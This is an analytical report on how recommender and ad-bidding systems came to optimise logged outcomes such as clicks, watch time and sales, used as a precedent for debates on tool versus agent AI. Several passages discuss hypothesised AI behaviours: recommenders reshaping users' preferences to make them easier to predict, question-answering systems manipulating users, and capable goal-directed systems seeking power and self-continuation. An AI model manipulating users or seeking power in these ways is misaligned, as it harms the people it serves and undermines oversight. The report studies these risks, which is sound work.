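# Recommender and Ad-Bidding Systems as a Precedent for AI Objectives Set by Commercial Outcomes

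## Asking for a deliverable and optimising an outcome

A recommender system selects and orders the items a person sees on a service, such as posts, videos, songs or products. An ad-bidding system decides how much to offer for the chance to show a particular advertisement to a particular person. Over time, firms came to tune both kinds of system to events they could log, such as clicks, minutes watched and purchases, and relied less on anyone's judgement of what the systems produced. That history bears on two questions in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm: where the objectives of AI systems come from, and whether commercial users have reason to make those objectives about the world.

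A shop that wants an advertisement for running shoes can specify the task in two ways. It can ask for a text that an experienced editor will rate highly, or for the text that sells the most shoes. The same software might receive either request, and might even return the same text, but the result is judged differently. An editor can assess the text for clarity, accuracy and tone before any customer sees it, whereas the shop has to run the ad and count sales to find out how well it sells.

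A *deliverable* is a finished piece of work that someone can judge without waiting for its effects, such as the ad text or a ranked list of articles. An objective is *output-directed* if the system can meet it by producing work that is judged good on inspection. It is *world-directed* if meeting it requires an event in the world after the system has acted, in this case a purchase.

The choice of objective changes which methods are rewarded. An editor who spots a false claim about the shoe's cushioning will mark the text down. Under the sales objective, the same claim raises the text's score for as long as it brings in buyers, unless the shop also counts returns and complaints or adds a rule against false claims. The sales objective also makes facts about the readers useful, such as who is short of sleep and likely to buy on impulse.

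The line between asking for a deliverable and optimising an outcome is less clear than the example suggests, because the editor's rating is itself an outcome. A system trained on her ratings is rewarded for its effect on her, and flattering her taste may earn as much reward as writing well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, similarly rewards outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators. The sales objective still reaches further than the editor's ratings. It depends on thousands of strangers whose reasons for buying nobody examines, while the shop can check the editor's judgement with a slower reading or a second editor.

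Ought, a research organisation that builds an AI research assistant, makes a similar but not identical distinction. It separates process-based systems, where people supervise the steps of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, where they supervise final results. For example, developers could train a business adviser on trades, product launches and hiring decisions according to the returns that followed, or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. A mixed version would imitate the human decisions and use predicted long-term metrics only to choose among actions that look about equally good. Ought classes a search engine tuned to users' ratings of documents as outcome-based. In this report's terms, those ratings are judgements of the output, since users give them by looking at the document.

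### Why the distinction matters for tool AI

A *tool AI* is a system that people use as an instrument and that has no goals of its own. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He used it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which then worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky agreed that an AI agent would be dangerous but argued that nobody needed to build one.

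Karnofsky's example of a tool, in the part of the 2012 critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the route. Karnofsky also described the difference between a tool and an agent more exactly. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the alternatives, whereas an agent executes A.

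Both programs share the first step, and P can be anything, including next month's shoe sales. The safety in Karnofsky's scheme therefore comes from the person who reads the summary and decides. A social media feed has no such person. The software works out which posts score best and shows them to the user, who doesn't see the scores or most of the alternatives. It is disputed whether this makes the feed an agent, but it doesn't quite work like Google Maps either.

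The reason for wanting a person in that position, or for wanting a system with no goals about the world at all, is that staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any aim. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work holding that a sufficiently capable system directed at a goal will tend to acquire these as subgoals, whatever the goal is. Their remedy is a predictor that estimates how probable statements are and whose training never uses the consequences of its published answers as a reward. They call this predictor disinterested. It could forecast that a certain ad would sell well, but its training would give it no incentive to choose whichever forecast sold more shoes. The case for it is a formal argument under stated assumptions, and the paper gives only requirements for part of the method, not a finished algorithm.

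*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws a similar boundary, using the example of a language model that completes the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". Generating a plan does not by itself make the model an agentic planner, because it may not be choosing its text to promote any objective. Others doubt that the boundary offers much protection. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists ways in which even a question-answering system could go wrong: its answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict.

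Commercial incentives raise a separate doubt. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, contrast an instruction to a tool, such as "send this email", with a task for an agent, such as "increase customer satisfaction", and argue that economic incentives strongly favour the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that an AI system may be able to exceed human performance without being an agent. It mentions *myopic systems* as a possible way to avoid dangerous subgoals, since they choose each action for its immediate predicted result and ignore later effects. But it still expects that pressure to reduce human oversight will push systems towards autonomy.

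These forecasts about incentives depend on whether buyers can get what they want by specifying outputs alone. If they can, a firm could order most of its AI work as deliverables and never give a system a goal about the world. But the shop in the example wants to sell shoes, and it cares about the editor's rating of an ad text only to the extent that good texts sell. Firms in recommending and ad bidding have already had to choose, at very large scale, between asking for a deliverable and optimising an outcome.

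### How a recommender works

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe recommenders as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, so the software has to infer what to show from other information, much of it the user's past behaviour. The details vary by service, but a typical system goes through these steps each time someone opens a feed:

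1. Candidates. Fast retrieval methods pick perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand items out of a much larger stock. Filters remove the ineligible ones, such as posts from accounts the user has blocked.
2. Predicted reactions. A model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click, reply or share, or how long the user will watch.
3. Ranking score. The software multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight that the firm has chosen and adds up the results.
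4. Display. The user sees the items with the highest scores, often after some adjustment for variety.
5. Logging. The service records what the user did with each item, including scrolling past it.
6. Retraining. Engineers use the new records to train the next version of the model.

In January 2026, the social network X published the code that ranks its feed, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. One component fetches posts from accounts the user follows and another searches the whole platform for similar material, according to codepointer's walk-through, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, then predicts engagement with each post. The whole sequence runs again for every timeline request.

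*Engagement* means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, taken as a sign of value. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's report on a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, says that engagement dominates in practice even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC, not only at companies funded by advertising. Every service needs some engagement, however it is funded, because a service with none has no users.

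### How an ad-bidding system works

Stray and colleagues note that services funded by advertising often use one recommender for content and another for ads, each with its own objective. The ad system's customer is the advertiser, who specifies the action it wants to pay for. This action is called the *conversion*, and it can be a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation.

Suppose the shoe shop gives an ad platform a budget of 500 dollars a day and asks for as many purchases as that money will bring. The shop also installs a piece of code on its checkout page so that the platform learns of each sale. From then on the sequence runs roughly as follows:

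1. Opportunity. Someone opens a page or app with space for an ad, and the platform gathers the ads eligible for that space. Each showing of one ad to one person is an impression.
2. Predicted response. A model estimates how likely this person is to click on the shop's ad and then to buy.
3. Bid. Software turns that estimate, the shop's goal and the remaining budget into an offer for this one impression. The name for this is *auto-bidding*, and it spares the advertiser from setting prices by hand.
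4. Auction. The platform compares the offers, commonly adjusting them for how well it expects each ad to perform, and shows the winner.
5. Logging. The platform records the impression, any click, and any purchase that the checkout code reports over the following days.
6. Adjustment. The records go into later predictions, and the software raises or lowers its bids to keep spending in line with the budget.

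The shop decides what to count as success and how much to spend on it, and the platform decides whether to show the ad to a given person at eleven at night. The shop may also supply several versions of the text and let the platform favour whichever brings more sales. The second request from the shoe example, for the text that sells most, is then a setting in an advertising account.

### Metrics, proxies and Goodhart's law

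Clicks, minutes watched and sales are *outcome metrics*, logged measures of events in the world. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. An outcome metric can also be a proxy. A news site that wants to serve its readers treats clicks as a proxy for their interest, and sales are a proxy if a shop really cares about profit or repeat customers. The editor's rating is not an outcome metric, but it is a proxy for the quality of an advertisement, so output-directed objectives have the problem of proxies too.

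Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target. Partnership on AI gives clickbait as the standard example. Early news recommenders took a click on a headline to mean that the article was valuable to the reader, but clickbait attracts clicks to articles that readers don't find valuable.

Suppose 100 readers of a local news site see the plain headline "Bus fares to rise 4% in March", 6 click, and 5 of those find the article useful. A second headline for the same story, "What the council just did to your commute", gets 14 clicks from 100 readers, but most of those who click leave at once and only 3 find the article useful. While editors wrote only plain headlines, clicks were a fair guide to usefulness, since stories with more clicks generally had more satisfied readers. Software that picks headlines by clicks chooses the second one, which more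 than doubles clicks but reduces useful visits from 5 to 3. Clicks are still counted accurately, but they are no longer a good guide to usefulness because the software searches for headlines that get clicks by other means.

Most designers cannot drop the metric, because most AI techniques optimise some set of metrics. As Stray and colleagues point out, those metrics define the system's objectives. A rule against false stories does not determine which true story to put first. Ranking the true stories requires some other criterion, which is open to the same problem.

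### How an outcome gets into a system

An outcome can shape a system through training or through the firm's choice of which version to keep. Three methods recur in this history.

*Supervised prediction* is training on past cases with known answers. Developers give a model records of users and posts, each marked with whether the user clicked, and adjust the model until its estimates fit the records. This training rewards only accuracy, so correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a click.

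In *reinforcement learning*, a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. If the reward is minutes watched over a week, the system gets a large reward for keeping someone watching and none for correctly predicting that they will stop. It can also learn to take an action today because doing so increases viewing later in the week.

A *launch test* is a randomised comparison of two versions of a system. The firm assigns some users to the current version and some to a new one, compares the metrics and keeps the version that did better. It can test any change this way, such as a new model, a different weight in the ranking score or a new button colour.

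Launch tests are the easiest of these to overlook, because no model in the system needs to have the outcome as its training target. If a firm ran hundreds of launch tests on weekly viewing time, that measure would shape its recommender even if every model in it were a supervised predictor of clicks. Bengio and colleagues, in their conditions for a disinterested predictor, forbid choosing among saved versions of a model by results measured after deployment, though they allow later observations to enter a subsequent training run as ordinary data. Their conditions would therefore rule out keeping whichever version raised sales, but might permit retraining on logs, depending on how engineers do it.

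A shop that cannot connect a sale to the ad text behind it has little choice but to ask the editor whether the text is good. If it has a log matching purchases to texts, it can train on purchases, bid for them and use them as the measure in launch tests, and the editor's opinion becomes optional. Recommender and advertising firms got such logs years ago. What happened to their objectives once they had them, and what follows for other AI systems?

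## Three views of what the history shows

People agree that recommender and advertising firms came to optimise outcomes they could log, but disagree about what drove the change and what it implies for other AI systems. The *metric view* is that a measurable outcome tends to become the objective wherever one is available, and that harm comes from the gap between the metric and what people value. The *firm view* is that the software only predicts reactions and ranks items, while managers choose the weights and pursue the outcome, so the history is evidence about companies and not about AI systems with goals. The *benefit view* is that outcome objectives mostly serve users and advertisers, firms find and correct the errors, and critics overstate the harm.

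No single author defends any of these in full. The numbered arguments combine premises from several people, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

### The metric view

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts *What failure looks like* (2019) by comparing persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he should. A campaign that wants his vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model his behaviour and search for whatever would persuade him. A friend who wants to help him decide can't use trial and error, because there is no quick result to check. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference, since it lets people search a huge number of strategies for achieving anything they can measure. He gives other examples, such as reducing reported crimes versus actually preventing crime.

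Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought reach a similar conclusion by considering how engineers build systems. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), they list keeping people engaged with videos and posts and persuading people in short conversations among the tasks with fast feedback. Feedback is very slow for policy and forecasts over decades.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe how a system of understandable parts can turn into one tuned to an outcome. Suppose a news feed has one component that scores how trustworthy a source is and another that scores how well an article suits the reader, each trained on human judgements. The engineers then start to track weekly reading time and adjust both components together to raise it. Reading time goes up, but the trustworthiness score is now whatever number helps to raise it, and nobody can interpret the score separately any more. They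 call outcome-based optimisation an *attractor*, a state that systems tend to move into and that is then hard to leave. They argue this because training the whole system end to end can almost always improve the result on any one metric. They point to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software built to maximise the probability of a click does better by changing people than by showing them what they already like. If it makes people more predictable, it can feed them items they are likely to click. He thinks people with more extreme political views are easier to predict in this way. Zach Freitas-Groff's *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the passage. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence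 Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) attributes to Russell the general premise behind this argument, that nobody can write down a reward that includes every goal and exception and gives each the right weight.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Trial and error improves a system only on results that someone can measure fairly soon after the system acts.
2. Services can log clicks, minutes watched and purchases within seconds or days. They can't log whether a reader is better informed or better off.
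3. A system tuned as a whole to one metric will almost always beat, on that metric, a system whose parts people judge separately. Firms that compete on the metric are therefore under pressure to make it the objective.
4. Every metric leaves out some of what people value, and a powerful enough search will find ways to raise the metric at the expense of what it leaves out. Changing the users is one such way.

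Therefore a measurable outcome tends to become the objective wherever firms can log one, and the harm grows as the optimisation gets stronger.

Freitas-Groff objects to the claim about changing users. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users to make them more predictable, but doubts that existing ones do. Doing so is hard, and he expects any gain from it to be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click.

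In an invented example, a reader clicks 10% of the ordinary items in her feed. A partisan video has only a 6% chance of a click, but watching it would make her partisan enough to click 12% of the next 100 items. Showing the video lowers expected clicks by 0.04 now, but watching it adds 2 later (100 × 0.02). A system rewarded for clicks over the whole period would show the video, and one that maximises the next click would not. But one video rarely changes anyone that much, and a realistic gain might be too small to detect among ordinary variation in clicks. If the video had a 14% chance of a click, both systems would show it, so an outside observer could not tell them apart.

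One commenter replied to Freitas-Groff that the deployed model is the one that did best in training, so it does not matter whether it radicalises anyone "intentionally". Someone replied that the explanation still matters, and asked whether training would have picked a different model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. They guessed that it would not, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway. Russell has since worked on the question in a Berkeley study of shifting preferences, which CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported on.

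The objection weakens the most alarming part of the metric view but doesn't affect most of the argument. Clickbait, for example, can arise without any plan to change people. Christiano's essay doesn't mention recommenders or depend on Russell's mechanism.

A commenter under Ought's post raised a different objection, which makes the metric view more pessimistic. Stuhlmüller and Byun had hoped that systems built from understandable parts could defend themselves. If one part proposed a change to improve the overall metric, another could reject it for blurring what each component was for. The commenter asked why the people maintaining the system would ever add such a rule, given the strong pressure in any real deployment to optimise end to end for the outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun had already conceded that the pull towards understandable parts looks much narrower than the pull towards outcomes.

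The same commenter suggested cost as a better reason for hope, because training one general vision network and reusing it in many robots is cheaper than training each robot end to end. Another reply was that a system tuned only to past outcomes may fail when conditions change, which its maintainers have their own reasons to avoid. Neither point seems to offer much protection with a large social media feed, because the operator can spread the cost of training over an enormous number of views and constantly retrains on new data.

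One detail makes it awkward to explain the history of recommenders with Ought's argument. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that systems with understandable parts were still ahead. Their evidence was that most software used machine learning only for small, fairly interpretable steps, such as predictive search, ranking and recommendation.

### The firm view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes those steps in detail in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A platform company may care about advertising revenue, returning users or civic goals, but these don't help the software decide which post to show someone right now, because there is no good way to measure how showing one post affects any of them. Engagement is useful because the software gets feedback on every post. So the core of the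 system is a prediction of how a user will engage with a post, based on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

Narayanan also rejects the idea that the software contains psychological insights into how to hook people. He says companies use behavioural expertise to design the interface, but the ranking algorithm mostly finds patterns in records of behaviour. Its predictions about individuals are poor. People engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok, so the system doesn't seem to be carrying out a plan for each user. But Narayanan warns that the predictions are accurate in the aggregate, and he thinks the algorithms are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, at that level.

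The clearest support for the firm view is the way predictions become a ranking. In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, staff set the weights by hand, and a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020 they cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Take two posts and, for simplicity, only these two reactions, with a like counting 1:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshare weight 30 | Score with reshare weight 1.5 |
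|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.2% | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.20 + 0.003 = 0.203 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 1% | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.065 |

The probabilities are invented. When someone at Facebook changes the old weight to the new one, the holiday photo moves above the political post, even though the model's predictions for both posts stay the same.

In *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compares feeds to vehicles built for different purposes. She says that business models drive the choices of the people who design the algorithms, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

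Eric Drexler makes the broader claim about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own aims. He proposes looking instead at how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and at the services those systems provide by performing tasks. Each service has a bounded task and bounded resources, and people can combine many services to cover a wide range of work. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product among others and denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*).

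These claims give the following argument:

1. The models that rank items learn to predict reactions, and their training rewards them for accuracy, whether or not anyone engages more.
2. People set the weights that turn the predictions into a ranking, and they can reverse the ranking by changing a weight.
3. Goals such as revenue and growth belong to managers, who choose weights and keep or discard versions of the system to advance those goals.
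4. Software can perform a bounded task extremely well without having any goal beyond it.

The history is therefore an example of how companies behave once they can measure what they want, not of AI systems acquiring goals about the world.

This argument is about individual components, but launch tests can tune the whole system to an outcome. Some of that tuning no longer needs a manager. Narayanan notes that methods called contextual bandits automate part of the work of running these tests and adjusting the system to the results.

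He also thinks engineers have very little control over the effects. Facebook's stated aim in 2018 was to show people more from friends and family, but in 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. If managers don't make the individual choices or foresee the results, they mainly contribute the choice of metric, which supporters of the metric view can accept.

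Narayanan's own explanation provides a reply. He argues that the engineers left themselves with little control because they want the system to be neutral between all content that doesn't break the rules or come close to it, and because they believe the data should settle what users want. If someone proposed ranking posts about work higher during office hours, an engineer might answer that the algorithm will discover this if users really want it. On this account, the lack of control results from how people at the company chose to build the software, and they could choose differently. This is a good answer to who is responsible, but it is less reassuring about other AI systems, whose developers may well hold the same two principles.

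Drexler's account also supports the firm view less than it first appears to. Ought points out that his services have clearly defined roles on a larger scale, but that each one may be optimised for outcomes. An ad bidder that generates as many shoe sales as it can on a budget of 500 dollars a day is a bounded service, but it also has a world-directed objective. The budget limits how much it can do to pursue sales without changing that objective.

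### The benefit view

The case for outcome objectives starts from the amount of material online. Instagram reported that people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before it introduced ranking. Putting the newest posts first is also an algorithm, as Narayanan points out, and it too favours people who already have a large audience. As an example of what ranking can add, he cites Princeton, which is too small to support an account devoted to its restaurants. TikTok can infer that he likes both Princeton and food, then find the occasional relevant video from accounts that mostly post about other things. He also credits algorithmic platforms with helping musicians and entertainers start earning a living without gatekeepers' approval.

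These are benefits of recommendation, and Narayanan doesn't think they require engagement as the target. But by his account, people have only experienced recommenders that optimise for engagement, so the benefits they have enjoyed came from those systems. Online shops offer more direct evidence. Amazon and Netflix found early on that recommendations drove a substantial share of purchases and rentals, and buying a product is better evidence of wanting it than looking at it. Advertisers can similarly argue that a shoe shop has less reason to worry about spending money on ads people ignore if it has the ad system optimise for purchases.

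The best-known defence by a platform insider of the view that companies can correct their systems' objectives is from Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook. In a 2019 Facebook exchange with Russell, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. LeCun expected mistakes, as there were with early jetliners and cars, and thought it was most important to be able to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He expected this to be much easier with machines than with people, since engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. LeCun was describing his own employer, so his account of its motives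 is not independent evidence.

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), by Stray and colleagues, collects cases from several companies in which builders modified recommenders to serve values such as diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. In a common method, which they call values engineering, people label examples according to some value and developers train a classifier on the labels. They also work through an attempt to increase the political diversity of a news recommender already in use. Firms can also have a commercial reason to look beyond the immediate metric. Narayanan reports a long-running test in which Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

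Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, argues that Instagram's design features aren't harmful in themselves. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), written after juries in New Mexico and California had found against the company, he asks readers to imagine Instagram with its endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications intact, but with every post a video of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted or harmed, he says. Masnick also criticizes Meta, which he accuses of putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety. His main worry is that if courts treat the presentation of posts as product design, websites will lose the protection that US law gives them against lawsuits over what their users post.

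The argument for the benefit view is then:

1. People face far more posts, videos and products than they can look through, so something has to put them in order.
2. What people click, watch and buy is good evidence of what they want, and firms have far more of it than they have ratings.
3. A firm whose metric departs too far from what people want will eventually lose users or advertisers. It therefore has a reason to find the error, and it can change the objective quickly.
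4. Critics blame the objective for harm that comes from particular content, or that would also occur if the feed were in some other order.

Therefore outcome objectives do more good than harm, and the history is an ordinary story of engineers improving a product.

Russell answered LeCun that Facebook's change of metric "makes my point for me". The company had stopped maximising clicks because they were the wrong objective, but only after putting that objective into a system that reached billions of people. Russell assumed that the replacement was another fixed objective, inside a corporation built to maximise profit. He also compared the damage to pollution, which a government can measure and tax, whereas nobody knows how to put a price on manipulated preferences. LeCun had already granted that good objectives are hard to design and that mistakes would happen, so they disagreed about whether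 correcting mistakes afterwards is good enough, which depends on how much damage occurs first and whether anyone can detect it.

Detection is the weaker part of the benefit view. If a new ranking spreads a false story during a launch test and the story affects an election, the result affects everyone, including people who never saw the new ranking, so the two groups in the test may look equally satisfied and equally likely to quit the app. Narayanan concludes that experiments on users cannot measure this kind of collective harm even in theory, because they assume that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's.

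Stray and colleagues partly answer this by recommending that a recommender's effects on values be evaluated with social science methods as well as engagement logs. Surveys can show that people regret what they watched, for example, but a survey of both groups in the election case would have the same problem. Labelled examples may help more here, because people can check whether a story is false. But they would then be judging the output, so this defence of outcome objectives depends partly on supplementing them.

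Masnick's thought experiment doesn't settle the matter either. His feed of nothing but paint drying shows that scrolling and autoplay need content to do harm, but it doesn't show that the choice among different kinds of content is harmless, because the feed has only one kind. The effect of an engagement objective depends on which videos the system puts first when it has a varied set to rank.

### Five points on which the views part

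Supporters of the three views expect different things from the record so far and from newer AI products. Some expectations in the table are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts the authors made.

| Disputed point | Metric view | Firm view | Benefit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms switched to outcomes | Logs let them improve faster than judgement did. Firms of every kind switched once they had logs. | Managers wanted revenue and growth. Objectives differ with the business model. | Behaviour was a better guide than ratings to what people wanted. Users and advertisers gained from the switch. |
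| Whether the systems pursue the outcome | Strong optimisers choose actions for their effects on people, including changes to what people want. | Deployed models predict the next reaction. Any pursuit of outcomes lies in weights and tests that people control. | It matters little, as long as the outcome is close to what people want. |
| What harm the objectives caused | Harm is greatest where metric and value diverge, and it grows as optimisation improves. | Harm varies with the choices of the firm, even when the software is similar. | Careful experiments find small effects, and people lose something useful when ranking is removed. |
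| How well firms corrected them | Fixes work for errors that firms can measure. Each new metric then has a gap of its own. | Fixes are technically easy and happen when managers have a reason to make them. | Firms find and fix most errors in the normal course of business. |
| Whether language-model products will follow | They will, as soon as operators can log engagement or sales. | It depends on how each company earns its money. | They may, and most of them will improve as a result. |

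A person can combine parts of different views without contradiction. Narayanan accepts much of the firm view's description of the software, but he also thinks many familiar problems of social media result fairly directly from optimising engagement, which is the metric view's claim about harm.

If the pursuit of revenue explains the switch, services without advertising should rely less on engagement. Partnership on AI found that engagement dominates in practice even at the BBC, which counts against a simple version of that explanation. The finding doesn't refute the firm view, since managers at a public broadcaster may also want a large audience to justify its funding.

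Correction is harder to use as a test, because Christiano also expects people to notice bad proxies and improve them for some time, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to repair. Facebook's decision to abandon clicks therefore fits his account as well as it fits LeCun's. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether each repair took more effort than the last and whether the new metric was any closer to what people valued. Because Christiano predicts success first and failure later, early successes are only weak evidence against his account, and the history of recommenders can give it only limited support.

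The firm view leads to the most specific prediction about language-model products. A company that sells subscriptions to businesses and a company that sells advertising could start from the same model. If the firm view is right, only the advertising company would have a strong reason to tune it to viewing time or purchases. On the metric view, the subscription company would also tune its model to renewals once it could log them, since a renewal is also an event in the world.

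## How recommenders moved from ratings to clicks and watch time

Early recommenders relied on people's ratings of each item. Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, had more than 8,000 groups by 1994 and carried over 100 megabytes of posts on an average day. Readers complained that they had to sift through most of it to find a few posts worth reading. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described software that let readers rate each post from 1 to 5 and predicted how much they would like the ones they hadn't opened.

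The predictions relied on the idea that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Suppose Ana and Ben have given similar ratings to dozens of articles, while Ana and Carl usually disagree. If Ben gives a new article a 5 and Carl gives it a 1, both ratings suggest that Ana will like it. Predicting ratings is an output-directed objective, because the system succeeds when readers think the articles it picked are good.

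Rating articles took effort. In an earlier pilot with seven people at a research lab, endorsing an article took a few seconds, much longer than moving on to the next one. Resnick and colleagues therefore reduced rating to one click or keystroke. Their software also recorded how many seconds people spent on each article, but did not yet use these times in its predictions. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later tried an improved version of the software with 250 users for seven weeks, on more than 20,000 articles.

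Predicting ratings became a famous research problem in 2006, when Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its members' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If the software predicts 3, 4 and 5 stars and the member gives 4, 4 and 3, the squared gaps are 1, 0 and 4, their average is 1.67 and the RMSE is about 1.29. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* loosely describes the RMSE as the average error. Netflix posted teams' scores on one set of ratings on a public leaderboard, but decided the prize using another set, for which it kept the scores secret.

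Netflix's software predicted ratings with an RMSE of 0.9525, and the prize target was 0.8572. After a year, the leading team had reduced this error by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adopted the two best algorithms but never used the full set of several hundred models that won the prize two years later. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), who worked on the company's recommendations at the time, explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then, Netflix was also trying to improve something other than the accuracy of its predicted ratings.

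### Why firms left ratings

The usual explanation for the shift is that ratings were scarce. Partnership on AI reports that designers struggled to get people to rate every post or film, so they turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using readers' click histories to choose stories for them. People who run recommenders told the 2020 workshop that only 1 or 2% of their users ever adjust a control, which suggests that most people won't work to improve their recommendations.

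Scarcity of ratings is a weaker explanation for Netflix, which had more than 5 billion ratings by 2012 and received 4 million more each day. Its members had streamed 2 billion hours in the last quarter of 2011, so they gave roughly one rating for every five hours of viewing. But how highly members rate a title can also differ from how likely they are to watch it. A member might give a harrowing documentary five stars and a sitcom three, then choose the sitcom on most weeknights. In the second part of their article, Amatriain and Basilico write that ranking by predicted rating alone can recommend titles that are too niche or unfamiliar, and can leave out titles that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. They suggest balancing predicted ratings with popularity.

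It isn't clear whether the member's ratings or her viewing choices better reflect what she values. Supporters of the benefit view can say that she wanted the sitcom and gave the documentary five stars partly out of respect for its seriousness. Supporters of the metric view can say that the stars were her considered opinion and that she picked the sitcom when she was tired. Viewing records alone aren't enough to settle this, because they look the same in either case.

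Streaming, which Netflix launched in 2007, also gave the company new data. DVD members chose films days or weeks before watching them, and Netflix got no feedback while they watched. With streaming, it could see whether someone finished a film or stopped partway. Amatriain and Basilico say the business objective was to maximise members' satisfaction and the share who kept subscribing each month, which correlated well with how much they watched. Netflix therefore gave the highest scores to the titles a member was most likely to "play and enjoy". It also found that members were more likely to stay subscribed when it placed the most personalised rows higher on the page.

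Subscription renewals are hard to optimise directly, and Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs struggle with such long-term outcomes. Viewing provides feedback on every item, which Narayanan saw as an advantage of engagement in general.

Netflix kept some explicit feedback, but in 2017 it replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, a thumbs-up means that the member likes a title and wants similar suggestions, so members were now requesting recommendations as well as judging what they had seen.

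This is fairly good evidence that measurability mattered. Netflix earned its money from subscriptions both before and after the change and sold no advertising at the time, but it began to optimise viewing once it could record it. The comparison is imperfect because streaming also changed how people chose films. Someone who can abandon a film after ten minutes and start another has less need for a careful prediction of its quality than someone who must wait days for a replacement disc.

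### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube's change from one logged measure to another can help explain why a firm prefers a particular metric. In 2011, it launched a machine learning system that chose recommendations to maximise video views. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director for search and recommendations, told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld magazine that views rose a lot and that the team was very happy at first.

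Staff then looked at individual sessions and found that some with many views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In one, a person searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video whose thumbnail suggested it showed the fight, but it only showed somebody talking about it. The viewer clicked on four videos before reaching the real footage. The system counted each click as a success, which favored recommending more videos like these.

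Suppose he watched each misleading video for 30 seconds and the fight for ten minutes. Software that counts views would score all the videos the same, while software that counts minutes would score the fight twenty times as high as each of the others. Goodrow's team concluded that watch time was a better estimate of a video's value to the viewer than clicks.

On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Goodrow said he worried until he saw in the data that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising significantly. Some video makers phoned to say the site must be broken. One had quit his job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos and said he would be unable to pay his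 mortgage.

YouTube explained the change publicly that August. It said that its earlier design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and that it now favoured videos that increased how much people watched, counting both the next video and the ones after it. It warned creators that shortening videos to raise their completion rate would not help, because it was optimising for longer viewing sessions. In October, YouTube extended the approach to search and described the results of its experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

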